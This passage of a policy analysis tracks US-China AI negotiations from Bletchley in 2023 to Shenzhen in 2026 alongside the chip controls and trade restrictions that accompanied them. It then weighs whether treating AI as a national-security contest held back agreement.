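Restrictions accompanied the talks under both presidents:

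| Meeting | What the two governments accepted | Restrictions at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A shared statement of risks | Wider American chip controls in October |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing in writing | Higher American tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars, announced the same day |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | American chip controls and a Chinese ban on metal exports in December |
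| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks between governments on AI | American guidance that Chinese-owned firms abroad still needed chip licences |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Chinese countermeasures in August against American limits on routers, drones and cables |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An understanding on military AI, according to Bessent, but absent from Xinhua's account | An American rule on remote computing three days before, and new blacklistings within a week |

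Describing AI as a security contest does not make agreement impossible, contrary to the strongest form of the critics' claim. Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China won, and less than two weeks later he was negotiating a way for the two countries to warn each other about accidents.

The talks also suggest that milder language doesn't necessarily bring more agreement. Biden's 2023 order on AI leaned towards treating the technology as a risk to be managed, yet the Geneva talks under his administration produced nothing in writing. Trump's officials talked constantly about dominance and obtained a dialogue and a channel, though only on paper. AI had become far more dangerous in the meantime, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of language alone. But it suggests that a frightening demonstration of the technology can matter more than how officials describe it.

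Nobody can tell from this record how much more the two governments would have agreed under another framing. The one direct piece of evidence that the wish to stay ahead held Trump back is his statement in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could have wanted that even if no safety advocate had ever mentioned national security, and he also dislikes regulation in general. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the value both countries place on AI for competing with each other limits their cooperation. They would still value it for that purpose if advocates described safety differently.

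The September agreement was about national security in a narrower sense. The American proposal covered incidents that could endanger either state, and it did not require anyone to promise to stop competing. After Shenzhen, Bessent likewise said that keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

A record of what negotiators proposed and then dropped would be much better evidence than the published texts. If American officials refused a Chinese request for firm reporting rules because the reports might help China catch up, the national-security framing would have done identifiable harm. It would not have done so if they refused because companies objected, or if China never made the request. Neither government has published such a record for the New York talks.
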